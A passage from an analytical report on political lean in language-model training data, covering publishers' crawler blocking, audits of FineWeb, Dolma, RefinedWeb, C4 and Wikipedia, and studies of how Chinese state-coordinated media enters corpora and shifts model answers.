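Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured websites' politics by their audiences. They used scores from earlier researchers, who had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its pages. A score of −1 means that only Democrats shared them, and +1 means that only Republicans did. About 15,200 sites had a score. Of those between −0.5 and +0.5, 18.5 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 per cent of sites further left and 7.0 per cent of sites further right.

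Both measures show more blocking by neutral sites than by left or right ones, but only the organisation's ratings show a large difference between left and right. To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose that neutral, left and right sites each supplied a third of the text in a new crawl before any blocking, and that every block removed an average amount of text.

| Group | Starting share (invented) | After blocks, using the organisation's ratings | After blocks, using audiences |
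|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or balanced | 33.3% | 19.2% | 30.5% |
| Left | 33.3% | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| Right | 33.3% | 43.9% | 34.8% |

Blocking creates a clear tilt to the right when measured with the organisation's ratings, but almost none when measured with the audience scores. The two measures cover different sites, and many of the sites with audience scores aren't news outlets, so neither set of figures disproves the other. But the 4.1 per cent figure alone is weak evidence that blocking pushes training data to the right.

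Publishers may block AI crawlers for commercial rather than political reasons. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) examines whether 8,082 rated outlets block the crawlers that AI companies use for search, not training. Newspapers made up 26 per cent of the outlets but 47 to 96 per cent of those that blocked crawlers, depending on the AI company. Newspapers sell their text, and some are suing AI companies over it, whereas people who run campaigning websites usually want their message to spread.

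### Blocks that robots.txt doesn't show

Some websites refuse to send their pages to a crawler, regardless of the rules in their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's home page under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. When the name was ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites refused the request. When it was Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent.

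The gap of 60 to 9 per cent therefore overstates the difference in what crawlers can reach, and for ClaudeBot there is no gap in this kind of blocking. Almost none of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had mentioned them in robots.txt, so the refusals may be a side effect of general protection against bots. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't run this test for GPTBot or CCBot.

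### Has the text in FineWeb changed?

If reliable and centrist outlets are withdrawing, their share of new training text should fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this by comparing FineWeb text from older and newer crawls, and published three sets of figures.

| Text from | Earlier | Later | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets rated high for factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% | 2020 to 2025 |
| Hyperpartisan right outlets | 19.3% | 24.8% | 2020 to 2025 |
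| Hyperpartisan left outlets | 18.9% | 22.4% | 2020 to 2025 |
| All hyperpartisan sites, by audience | 27.7% | 31.0% | 2020 to 2025 |
| Hyperpartisan left sites | – | up by 54.6% | Before and after 2023 |
| Hyperpartisan right sites | – | up by 43.5% | Before and after 2023 |
| Balanced sites | – | down by 11.3% | Before and after 2023 |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't state what each percentage is a share of, and the percentages can't all be shares of the same total. The second and third rows must describe only text from sites with a political rating. If they described the whole corpus, hyperpartisan outlets would have supplied 47 per cent of FineWeb in 2025. That is inconsistent with C4, where even the 1,000 largest sites together hold only 8 per cent of the tokens.

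The 0.26 per cent in the first row looks like a share of all tokens. More than half of the rated outlets in Zhou and colleagues' study scored high or very high for factual reporting, so these outlets could hardly supply less than half a per cent of the text from rated outlets. Comparing 0.26 directly with 24.8 would be badly misleading, because it would suggest that right-wing partisan text outweighs reliable news by almost a hundred to one.

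The last three rows are hard to reconcile with the fourth. If left, right and balanced sites together make up 100 per cent, a fall of 11.3 per cent in the balanced share can offset the increases on the left and right only if hyperpartisan sites started with 17 to 21 per cent of the total. The fourth row puts their share at 27.7 per cent in 2020. The periods aren't identical, so both could be right, but the size of the change is uncertain. All the figures show that the hyperpartisan share grew, on the left as well as on the right.

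The audience scores probably count many university and church pages as "hyperpartisan" because of who shares them, even if the pages don't discuss politics. The word pairs most typical of the left group included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. "Jesus" with "God" was typical of the right group.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the change. Their comparison starts in 2020, three years before blocking started rising sharply, and the mix of sites that Common Crawl visits could have changed for other reasons. The whole decline in highly factual news amounts to 0.2 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. This decline would matter most for recent events, since there is less other text about them.

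The rise in FineWeb's "educational" share since 2022 is evidence for the opposite, but it is also inconclusive. About twenty months of that period came before OpenAI announced GPTBot's rules, and a page can count as educational without being news.

### How much do the blocks keep out?

When a site starts blocking a crawler, its pages remain in older crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that now block CCBot. Developers who build on old releases still have that text. Blocking therefore mostly affects newer text, so a model could be trained on plenty of newspaper coverage of the 2020 American election but much less of later ones.

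Some publishers are now trying to restrict access to archived copies as well. According to a Wired article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Internet Archive Is Increasingly Restricted by Publishers*, 23 major news sites block the crawler commonly used for the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude from two studies that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl follow it. Other bots don't, and the share of AI bots bypassing voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. A company can also get the text without breaking the rules, for example by hiring an intermediary to collect it, as *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits* points out.

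Articles from sites that block training crawlers can also reach training data through chatbots. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text and a different crawler, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages that a user asks about. If a site blocks only GPTBot, its articles can still appear in users' conversations, and a company that trains on those conversations may end up training on the articles.

Publishers often restrict crawlers that collect training data more than crawlers used for search. Zhu found that, among highly factual outlets, the share restricting training crawlers was 18 percentage points higher than the share restricting search crawlers. Among the least factual outlets, the gap was 4 points. Reliable news is therefore easier for a chatbot to look up than for its developer to train on. Zhou and colleagues found that blocking the search company Perplexity's crawler reduced the number of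 visitors a site received from Perplexity by 46 to 48 per cent.

Blocks also affect some AI companies more than others. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checked 504 publishers in 2026 for its monitor *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and found that 194 blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Of those, 86 per cent also blocked Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, and about 27 publishers did not.

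### Licensed and purchased text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing others. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. OpenAI may therefore be able to train on recent articles that its rivals can't collect. Publishers can also deliver text directly under a licence, which studies of robots.txt would not detect.

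Licensing deals favour publishers that are big enough to negotiate and AI companies that can afford to pay. Reddit has licensed its posts to OpenAI and Google, reportedly for $60 million to $70 million each. A small local newspaper that blocks crawlers is less likely to get such an offer, so its reporting may drop out of new training data.

Companies can also buy text that was never on the web. DiResta and Klonick describe how Google won a bankruptcy auction in August 2026 for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a defunct American carrier. Google would pay $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages, with personal information removed. The sale wasn't yet final when they wrote, and Google hadn't explained how it would use the records in training. Companies still in business don't sell their staff's emails, so a model that learned about office life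 from purchases like this would learn mostly from businesses that had failed.

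## Does the political text lean one way?

Ceron and colleagues found more documents labelled left-leaning than right-leaning in every open dataset they sampled. The latest version of their paper covers data from each stage of Olmo 3's training and two older datasets: RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl used for the Falcon models, and the Pile, used for the Pythia research models.

| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Right-leaning share of the two |
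|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 1.77 | 36% |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Mid-training | 1.66 | 38% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 2.27 | 31% |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 2.55 | 28% |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 6.28 | 14% |
| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 4.46 | 18% |

The classifier labelled most documents neutral. In the first four rows, it labelled an average of 5.4 per cent left or right. In the two post-training sets, which lean furthest, the figure was only about 2.5 per cent.

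The keywords for one of the main topics in the example answers include "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so some of the political text there probably shows an assistant declining to repeat a stereotype. A classifier that counts social justice as a left-wing position could label such an answer left, although many conservatives would also decline.

Ceron and colleagues describe RefinedWeb and the Pile as the least curated corpora in their study, and both lean further left than Dolma 3. This is some evidence that quality filters don't create the imbalance, but the corpora also differ in age and sources.

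The ratios have changed between versions of the work. For Olmo 2, the team counted 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents in a pretraining sample of 299,915, a ratio of 2.75 to 1. The lower ratio for Olmo 3 may be due to different text or changes to the classifier.

### How the classifier works

Labelling 100,000 documents takes about a day on one graphics processor, so the team worked from uniform samples. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, read each sampled document and chose left, neutral or right. The team combined their choices as follows:

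1. If the models agreed, their label stood.
2. If one chose neutral and the other chose a side, the document counted as belonging to that side.
3. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's choice stood.

The prompt told the models to consider partisan language, party positions, and what a document emphasises or leaves out. It defined left as a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints, and right as a clear bias towards Republican or conservative ones. The models therefore classified British or Indian articles by an American standard. The prompt also listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the tax's official name, so a neutral guide to paying it would contain a term the prompt listed as left-leaning.

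The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. The team tried 14 prompts on news articles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had an average F1 score across the three labels of 0.74 with the chosen prompt, but 0.49 with another. Qwen and Gemma each scored about 0.71 with the chosen prompt.

Classifiers may also label an article's politics based on its publisher rather than its argument. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that existing models tended to predict an article's source even when trained only to predict its bias. Ceron and colleagues used general models without training them on the task, which may reduce the problem, but the models could still use the newspaper's name when an article mentions it.

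### Could labelling errors explain the lean?

The team tested the classifier on American news articles that two people with postgraduate degrees had scored from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). An undergraduate settled their disagreements. The test set had 1,148 left-leaning, 1,148 neutral and 627 right-leaning articles. The combined classifier missed more of the left articles than of the right ones, and it gave 14 per cent of the neutral articles a political label.

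On their own, Qwen and Gemma each found only about half of the left articles, compared with 59 per cent for the two combined, but they mislabelled only 9 or 10 per cent of the neutral ones. The second rule finds more political text but also produces more false alarms. That may be acceptable for the test articles, of which 39 per cent are neutral, but it is riskier in a corpus where about 94 per cent of the documents are neutral.

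The team also tested the classifier on documents from the training data, but only on those whose stances on eight policy issues were all left-wing or all right-wing. They left out the others because a document with no stance on those issues might still have a political lean. Because the test had no neutral class, it measures how well the classifier separates left from right but does not measure how often it labels neutral text, such as a recipe or a product review, as political.

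That missing error rate matters most because errors on neutral documents, if lopsided enough, could account for the whole gap between left and right. If 5.4 per cent of documents are political and they split in Dolma 3's ratio, the gap is only 1.5 per cent of all documents. The tests show no sign of errors that lopsided, but they don't rule them out.

The neutral documents also include some political text. When the team sorted 30,000 of them by topic, 658 fell into a group named "Government and Elections". The ratios leave out text like this, so they describe the balance only among text with a detected lean, not among everything written about politics.

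### Counting by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues separately counted documents by news outlet, using the 94 American outlets their test articles came from. They rated each outlet left or right by whether it had more left-leaning or right-leaning articles among those labelled, ignoring neutral ones. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9 per cent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6 per cent in Dolma 3 and 79.9 per cent in Dolmino 3.

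This is weaker confirmation than it appears. The paper calls the estimate "classifier-free", but it also says the team restricted the count to documents the classifier had labelled left or right. If so, a bias in the classifier would affect both results.

The list of outlets also leans left, with 74 on the left and 20 on the right. If each outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79 per cent would have come from the left. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from the list, so the imbalance is informative only to the extent that the list represents American news.

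However, the ratings that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used show slightly more FineWeb text from hyperpartisan right outlets than from hyperpartisan left ones. Both results could be true, since "hyperpartisan" excludes milder outlets such as mainstream newspapers.

### One worldview or several?

Filingeri's claim of "a single progressive worldview" is about homogeneity, which these counts can partly test. A common measure of variety is entropy,

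$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$

where $p_i$ is the share of documents with viewpoint $i$. Entropy is easier to read after converting it to an effective number of viewpoints, $e^H$, which is the number of equally common viewpoints that would have the same entropy. With two labels, it ranges from 1, when every document is on one side, to 2, when the sides are equal.

In Dolma 3, 64 per cent of the documents with a political leaning are on the left and 36 per cent are on the right. This split has an entropy of 0.654, which is equivalent to 1.92 equally common viewpoints out of a possible 2. The equivalent figure is 1.81 for the Pile, 1.61 for the preference pairs and 1.49 for the example answers. Filingeri's phrase is therefore a poor description of the pretraining text, unless the classifier's errors are very large. It is more accurate for the example answers, where about six in seven leaning documents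 are on the left.

The effective number falls slowly as a corpus becomes lopsided. An 80 to 20 split still scores 1.65, so a figure near 2 doesn't mean the sides are balanced.

Two labels also can't show how much variety there is within a side. Suppose that Dolma 3's left-leaning documents were evenly divided among four schools of thought, and its right-leaning ones among three. Counting each school separately, the effective number would be

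$1.92 \times 4^{0.64} \times 3^{0.36} \approx 6.9$

If the left-leaning documents were all copies of one press release and the right-leaning ones all copies of another, the figure would be 1.92. These two corpora can't be distinguished using the published labels.

The team's topic analysis suggests at least some variety in subject matter, though not necessarily in opinion, because one party's platform covers many topics. Right-leaning documents often discussed markets, Christianity, gun laws and net neutrality, while left-leaning ones often discussed minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy.

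### Which issues lean furthest?

The lean varies a lot between policies. Ceron and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B label documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight issues. The table uses their counts for RefinedWeb and for Olmo 2's example answers to show the left-wing share of documents that took a side.

| Issue | Left-wing side | RefinedWeb | Example answers (Olmo 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Support | 79% | 97% |
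| Liberal society, such as minority rights | Support | 76% | 97% |
| Free markets and deregulation | Oppose | 74% | 71% |
| Budget cuts and spending restraint | Oppose | 71% | 77% |
| A larger welfare state | Support | 68% | 92% |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 61% | 86% |
| Law and order | Oppose | 57% | 69% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 54% | 84% |

RefinedWeb is close to evenly divided on migration, but nearly four in five of its documents on the environment take the left-wing side. The example answers lean further left on almost every issue, though some of their figures rest on few documents, such as the 73 that took a side on spending.

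These labels contain errors too. On 200 test documents per issue, Qwen's average precision was 0.77, and for law and order it was 0.69. The small leans on migration and on law and order could easily be the result of labeling errors, but the large ones on the environment and minority rights are harder to explain by such errors.

### A separate audit of C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) audited C4 by topic and also found a lean to the left. It covered 15 disputed topics, including abortion rights, gun control and tax increases. Its code repository, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, contains the keywords and search queries used to find pages on each topic.

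Language models then scored the pages from several political perspectives. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a consultancy's summary of the study, describes four personas: a left-wing supporter of the policy, a left-wing opponent, a right-wing supporter and a right-wing opponent. Each persona scored a page separately for political orientation, where negative means left, and stance, where negative means opposed.

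For an editorial on tax reform, the orientation scores were 0.1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, in that order. The stance scores were 0, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.8, which differ enough that relying on a single prompt is risky. Using several personas reveals these differences, but a language model playing a conservative may not rate a page as a conservative would.

You and colleagues then used equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test asks whether the average score differs from zero, and with enough pages even a trivial lean will pass. An equivalence test starts with a margin $\delta$ that the researchers consider too small to matter. It treats the average $\mu$ as practically neutral only if the data reject both of these possibilities:

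$\mu \leq -\delta \quad \text{and} \quad \mu \geq \delta$

If the margin were 0.1, for example, an average of −0.02 with an error of 0.01 either way would count as neutral, although it is below zero. Failing the test doesn't prove a lean, because the sample may be too small. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, since two scores for each of 15 topics give 30 chances to find a result by chance.

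According to OwnYourAI, 11 of the 15 topics (73 per cent) leaned left and 12 (80 per cent) had a supportive stance. You et al. found strong progressive leans on social and cultural subjects, including gender equality and abortion rights, but fairly balanced text on economics. Because the percentages count topics rather than documents, choosing more economic topics could have changed them.

The two audits disagree about economics. In C4, text about the free market leaned right and supported it, according to OwnYourAI. In RefinedWeb, documents opposing free markets and deregulation outnumbered supporting ones by almost three to one. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so the difference probably comes more from the audits' methods than from the text. For example, a keyword search for "free market" may find mostly its advocates and miss critics who write about privatisation or corporate power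 instead. Both audits found a left lean on social issues and the environment, so that finding is more reliable than any claim about economics.

### Do models take the same positions as their training data?

Ceron and colleagues also measured the stances models expressed on the eight issues and compared them with those in the documents. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it had trained on, the average correlation was 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of stances rose and fell together perfectly from issue to issue, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 or 0.92 in the base model and reached 0.96 after training on the example answers.

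Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, one for each issue. For Falcon and RefinedWeb, the correlation is 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it is 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

A high correlation also can't show that a model got its positions from its own corpus, because the corpora are so alike. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If a model $M$ correlates with corpus $A$, and $A$ correlates with corpus $B$, then the correlation between $M$ and $B$ can't be lower than

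$r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{MA}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}$

For Falcon, RefinedWeb and the Pile, this is about 0.84. Falcon's answers therefore match the Pile better than Pythia's do, even though Pythia was trained on the Pile and Falcon's listed training data doesn't include it.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish causation. Models may absorb their positions from web text, or developers' post-training choices may happen to match the web's lean. The pattern already appears in Olmo 3's base model, before post-training, which favours the first explanation.

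The C4 audit found weaker correlations. OwnYourAI reports 0.56 for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and 0.40 for Google's Gemma-3-4B, though the Gemma result was not statistically significant. Llama's answers matched the direction of C4's stance on 13 of the 15 topics, and Gemma's matched on 12.

### Is Wikipedia slanted?

Critics often blame Wikipedia for the politics of AI systems, and researchers have audited it for much longer than they have audited training corpora. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu began by searching for phrases that one American party used more than the other. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* explains that they started with 111,216 articles containing "democrat" or "republican" and kept just over 70,000 after removing those on other countries' politics. In early work, they found that Democratic phrases were more common. But one of those phrases was "estate tax", so the method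 has the same weakness as the prompt that Ceron and colleagues used.

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured sentiment instead. He took 1,628 political terms from existing lists, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations, and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether sampled Wikipedia paragraphs used each term positively, neutrally or negatively. He found a "mild to moderate" tendency to mention right-leaning public figures more negatively than left-leaning ones. The tendency appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors and journalists, among others, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

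In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a reply in the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer (2024) accepted that the results deserved attention but questioned what they meant. Rozado hadn't checked GPT-3.5's labels against human ones, and at least one label in the published data appears wrong. GPT-3.5 labelled a paragraph as positive about the Yankee Institute, a conservative think tank, although the paragraph only listed the institute among a former politician's appointments.

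Bayer also argued that an unbiased encyclopedia would not necessarily describe both sides equally favorably. Wikipedia's policy is to represent published views in proportion to their presence in reliable sources. If one party's politicians have had more scandals, or newspapers have covered them more harshly, an article that follows the policy will be more negative about them. Bayer added that most of the lists were American, while Wikipedia's readers and editors are international. In 2006, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales similarly argued that English speakers worldwide are slightly more liberal than Americans.

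Choosing which sources count as reliable can itself produce a slant. *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (Bayer, 2023) reviews a study that found a liberal tilt in the news outlets Wikipedia cites, even after accounting for the outlets' reliability. According to a report cited by AllSides, a company that rates outlets' politics, Wikipedia considered 84 per cent of left-leaning outlets "generally reliable" but none of the right-leaning ones, and classed 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets as generally unreliable or worse. This could reflect prejudice among editors, a real difference in accuracy, or both, and counting the ratings isn't enough to tell which.

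*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used a more international sample. It compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is written by Grok. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The researchers then related the ratings to experts' scores for each politician's party.

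Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia's articles were somewhat more favourable to politicians from parties that supported LGBT equality and immigration, but the effects were small. When a party's LGBT score was one standard deviation higher, its politicians' articles were rated 0.077 points more favourable on a scale from −2 to 2. A party's economic policy had no significant effect. You and colleagues found the same pattern in C4, a left lean on social issues but not on economics.

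All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though Grok did so by only a small margin. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right. The models differed widely in strictness, with Claude rating 25 per cent of all articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87 per cent. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare these ratings with human judgments.

Grokipedia is also the nearest thing yet to Musk's proposal to rewrite human knowledge. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. The classifier rated nine in ten Republican biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia. Democratic biographies barely differed on average, but the most liberal politicians' biographies were further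 left on Grokipedia, and the most conservative politicians' were further right. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, a given difference in the subjects' politics corresponded to about twice as large a difference in the authors' apparent politics on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a political position from describing one. It may label a factual sentence about a senator's votes against abortion as conservative, and such sentences probably account for some of the slope on both sites. The same problem affects counts of left- and right-leaning documents in a training corpus, where a profile of an activist may be hard to distinguish from the activist's own pamphlet.

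Wikipedia's slant may reach AI systems. Rozado found a mild to moderate correlation between the associations that political names have in Wikipedia and those they have in OpenAI's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. He thought Wikipedia's influence was the most likely explanation but could not rule out a common cause, such as newspapers that shape both. Olmo 3's developers took very little of its pretraining text directly from Wikipedia, so most of that model's lean must come from other sources.

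## How does state control of media enter training data?

The audits of political lean used American definitions of left and right, which don't help much in classifying a newspaper article that praises the Chinese Communist Party's latest congress. For countries where the government controls the press, researchers have measured how much training text expresses the government's position and whether models repeat it. The most thorough attempt is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines six studies, five of them about China.

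### Searching a corpus for scripted news

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, gives newspapers scripts to print. Earlier research identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that appeared to follow such scripts. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news. They call both sets of articles "state-coordinated media".

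They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. A web page often surrounds an article with menus and other stories, so they didn't require an exact copy. They split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measured the overlap by cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, that is

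$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A| \times |B|}}$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and $|A \cap B|$ is the number they share. Two documents with 500 sequences each, 100 of them shared, score 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 per cent of them and the other in 95 per cent.

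About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, often official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still miss nearly nine in ten. The ten sites with the most matches include the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

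Such a block would also remove many pages without any scripted text. Chinese government and court websites supply 1.65 per cent of the documents. That is almost the same as the share of documents that matched, but the two groups contain mostly different documents. Matches from known government and news sites make up only 0.2 per cent of the corpus, so at most about one in eight of the government and court pages can be a match.

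Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this ratio compares copied wording found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. A fairer ratio is about 12 to 1. It comes from their search for wording from 745,640 Wikipedia articles, which used the same method and matched 0.13 per cent of the corpus.

### Have commercial models seen this text?

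OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated phrases. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of this material and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese corpus.

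Some of these phrases are party slogans, such as one that lists the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". A model could have learned that slogan from thousands of ordinary pages, even if its training data contained no newspaper articles, so the team also tested short passages chosen at random from scripted articles. The models could reproduce some of those too.

### What happens when a model trains on scripted news?

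For the third study, the team took Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its next-token training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted news. A second trained on state-controlled but unscripted news, matched to the first set by topic, year and length. A third trained on other Chinese web pages of similar length. Every version then received the same instruction training in English.

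GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language prompts about China with the answers of a model that had received only the instruction training. When a version had been trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less often. The table summarises the versions' answers to one question.

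| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The matched news is the most useful comparison because it shows that the effect doesn't come only from training on Chinese text or on text about Chinese politics. But the 80 per cent figure is how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The scripted news also came at the end of the model's next-token training, when text tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix it with other text. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely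 their setup resembles commercial training.

The scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the training text, and smaller in Korean. If commercial models behave the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### Asking the same question in two languages

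The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. The team translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which prompt produced which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

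The figure was 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus when a language model judged the answers to a similar set of questions about China. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. On some models, prompts in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

The fifth study used real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers differed in the same direction. All these models are now old, but the team has since repeated the memorisation test and the main language comparisons on newer ones. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that the results held.

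### Comparing two ways of writing Chinese

English and Chinese differ in much more than their political text, and translation can change a question's meaning. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided most of this problem by comparing two scripts for the same language. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in both scripts.

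They first searched Common Crawl for 326 domains belonging to the Chinese government, state media and other sites that follow the country's censorship rules, and found content from 325 of them. A domain counted if even one of its pages appeared, so this shows that the archive contains censored text but not how much.

They then asked seven models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and the names of dissidents, plus 491 random nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional Chinese answer described mass detention and genocide.

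Every model showed a difference on at least one measure, but the measures often disagreed. Four of the seven models gave significantly more opinionated answers to Traditional prompts. A classifier trained to recognise censored text also picked out the Simplified answers for four models, but only two models showed both differences. The researchers counted a difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence of censorship. Overall, the models refused Traditional prompts more often (9,835 times against 7,850), which is hard to explain by censorship of Simplified text. Writers in Taiwan may also disagree with writers in Beijing for reasons other than censorship, and using random nouns as a control can't account for political disagreement.

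### Does the pattern hold outside China?

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. Much of the text in that language is therefore more likely to have come from one country's media. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores.

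The local-language answer was more often the more favourable one in countries with a less free press. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the two GPT models tended to give less favourable answers in the local language.

This is a correlation across only 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth and in how much people publish online. General politeness in some languages is a less likely explanation, because the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern also mostly held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

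### How strong is the case?

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state influence on training text best explains the results of all six studies together. Their argument is weakest where it extends the Llama experiment to commercial models, because nobody outside the companies can retrain those models without the state-coordinated text.

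The gap between Chinese and English answers has at least two other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China even without a script. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since even ordinary Chinese web pages moved the answers somewhat. Post-training could also work differently in each language, for example if a company uses far more English examples.

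A model's developer can affect its answers more than the language of the prompt does. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares answers to 145 political questions. Models from China refused to answer more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers than models from elsewhere. These differences were larger than those between Chinese and English prompts. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their prompts.

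This can happen without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind.

### Do Russian networks publish for AI models?

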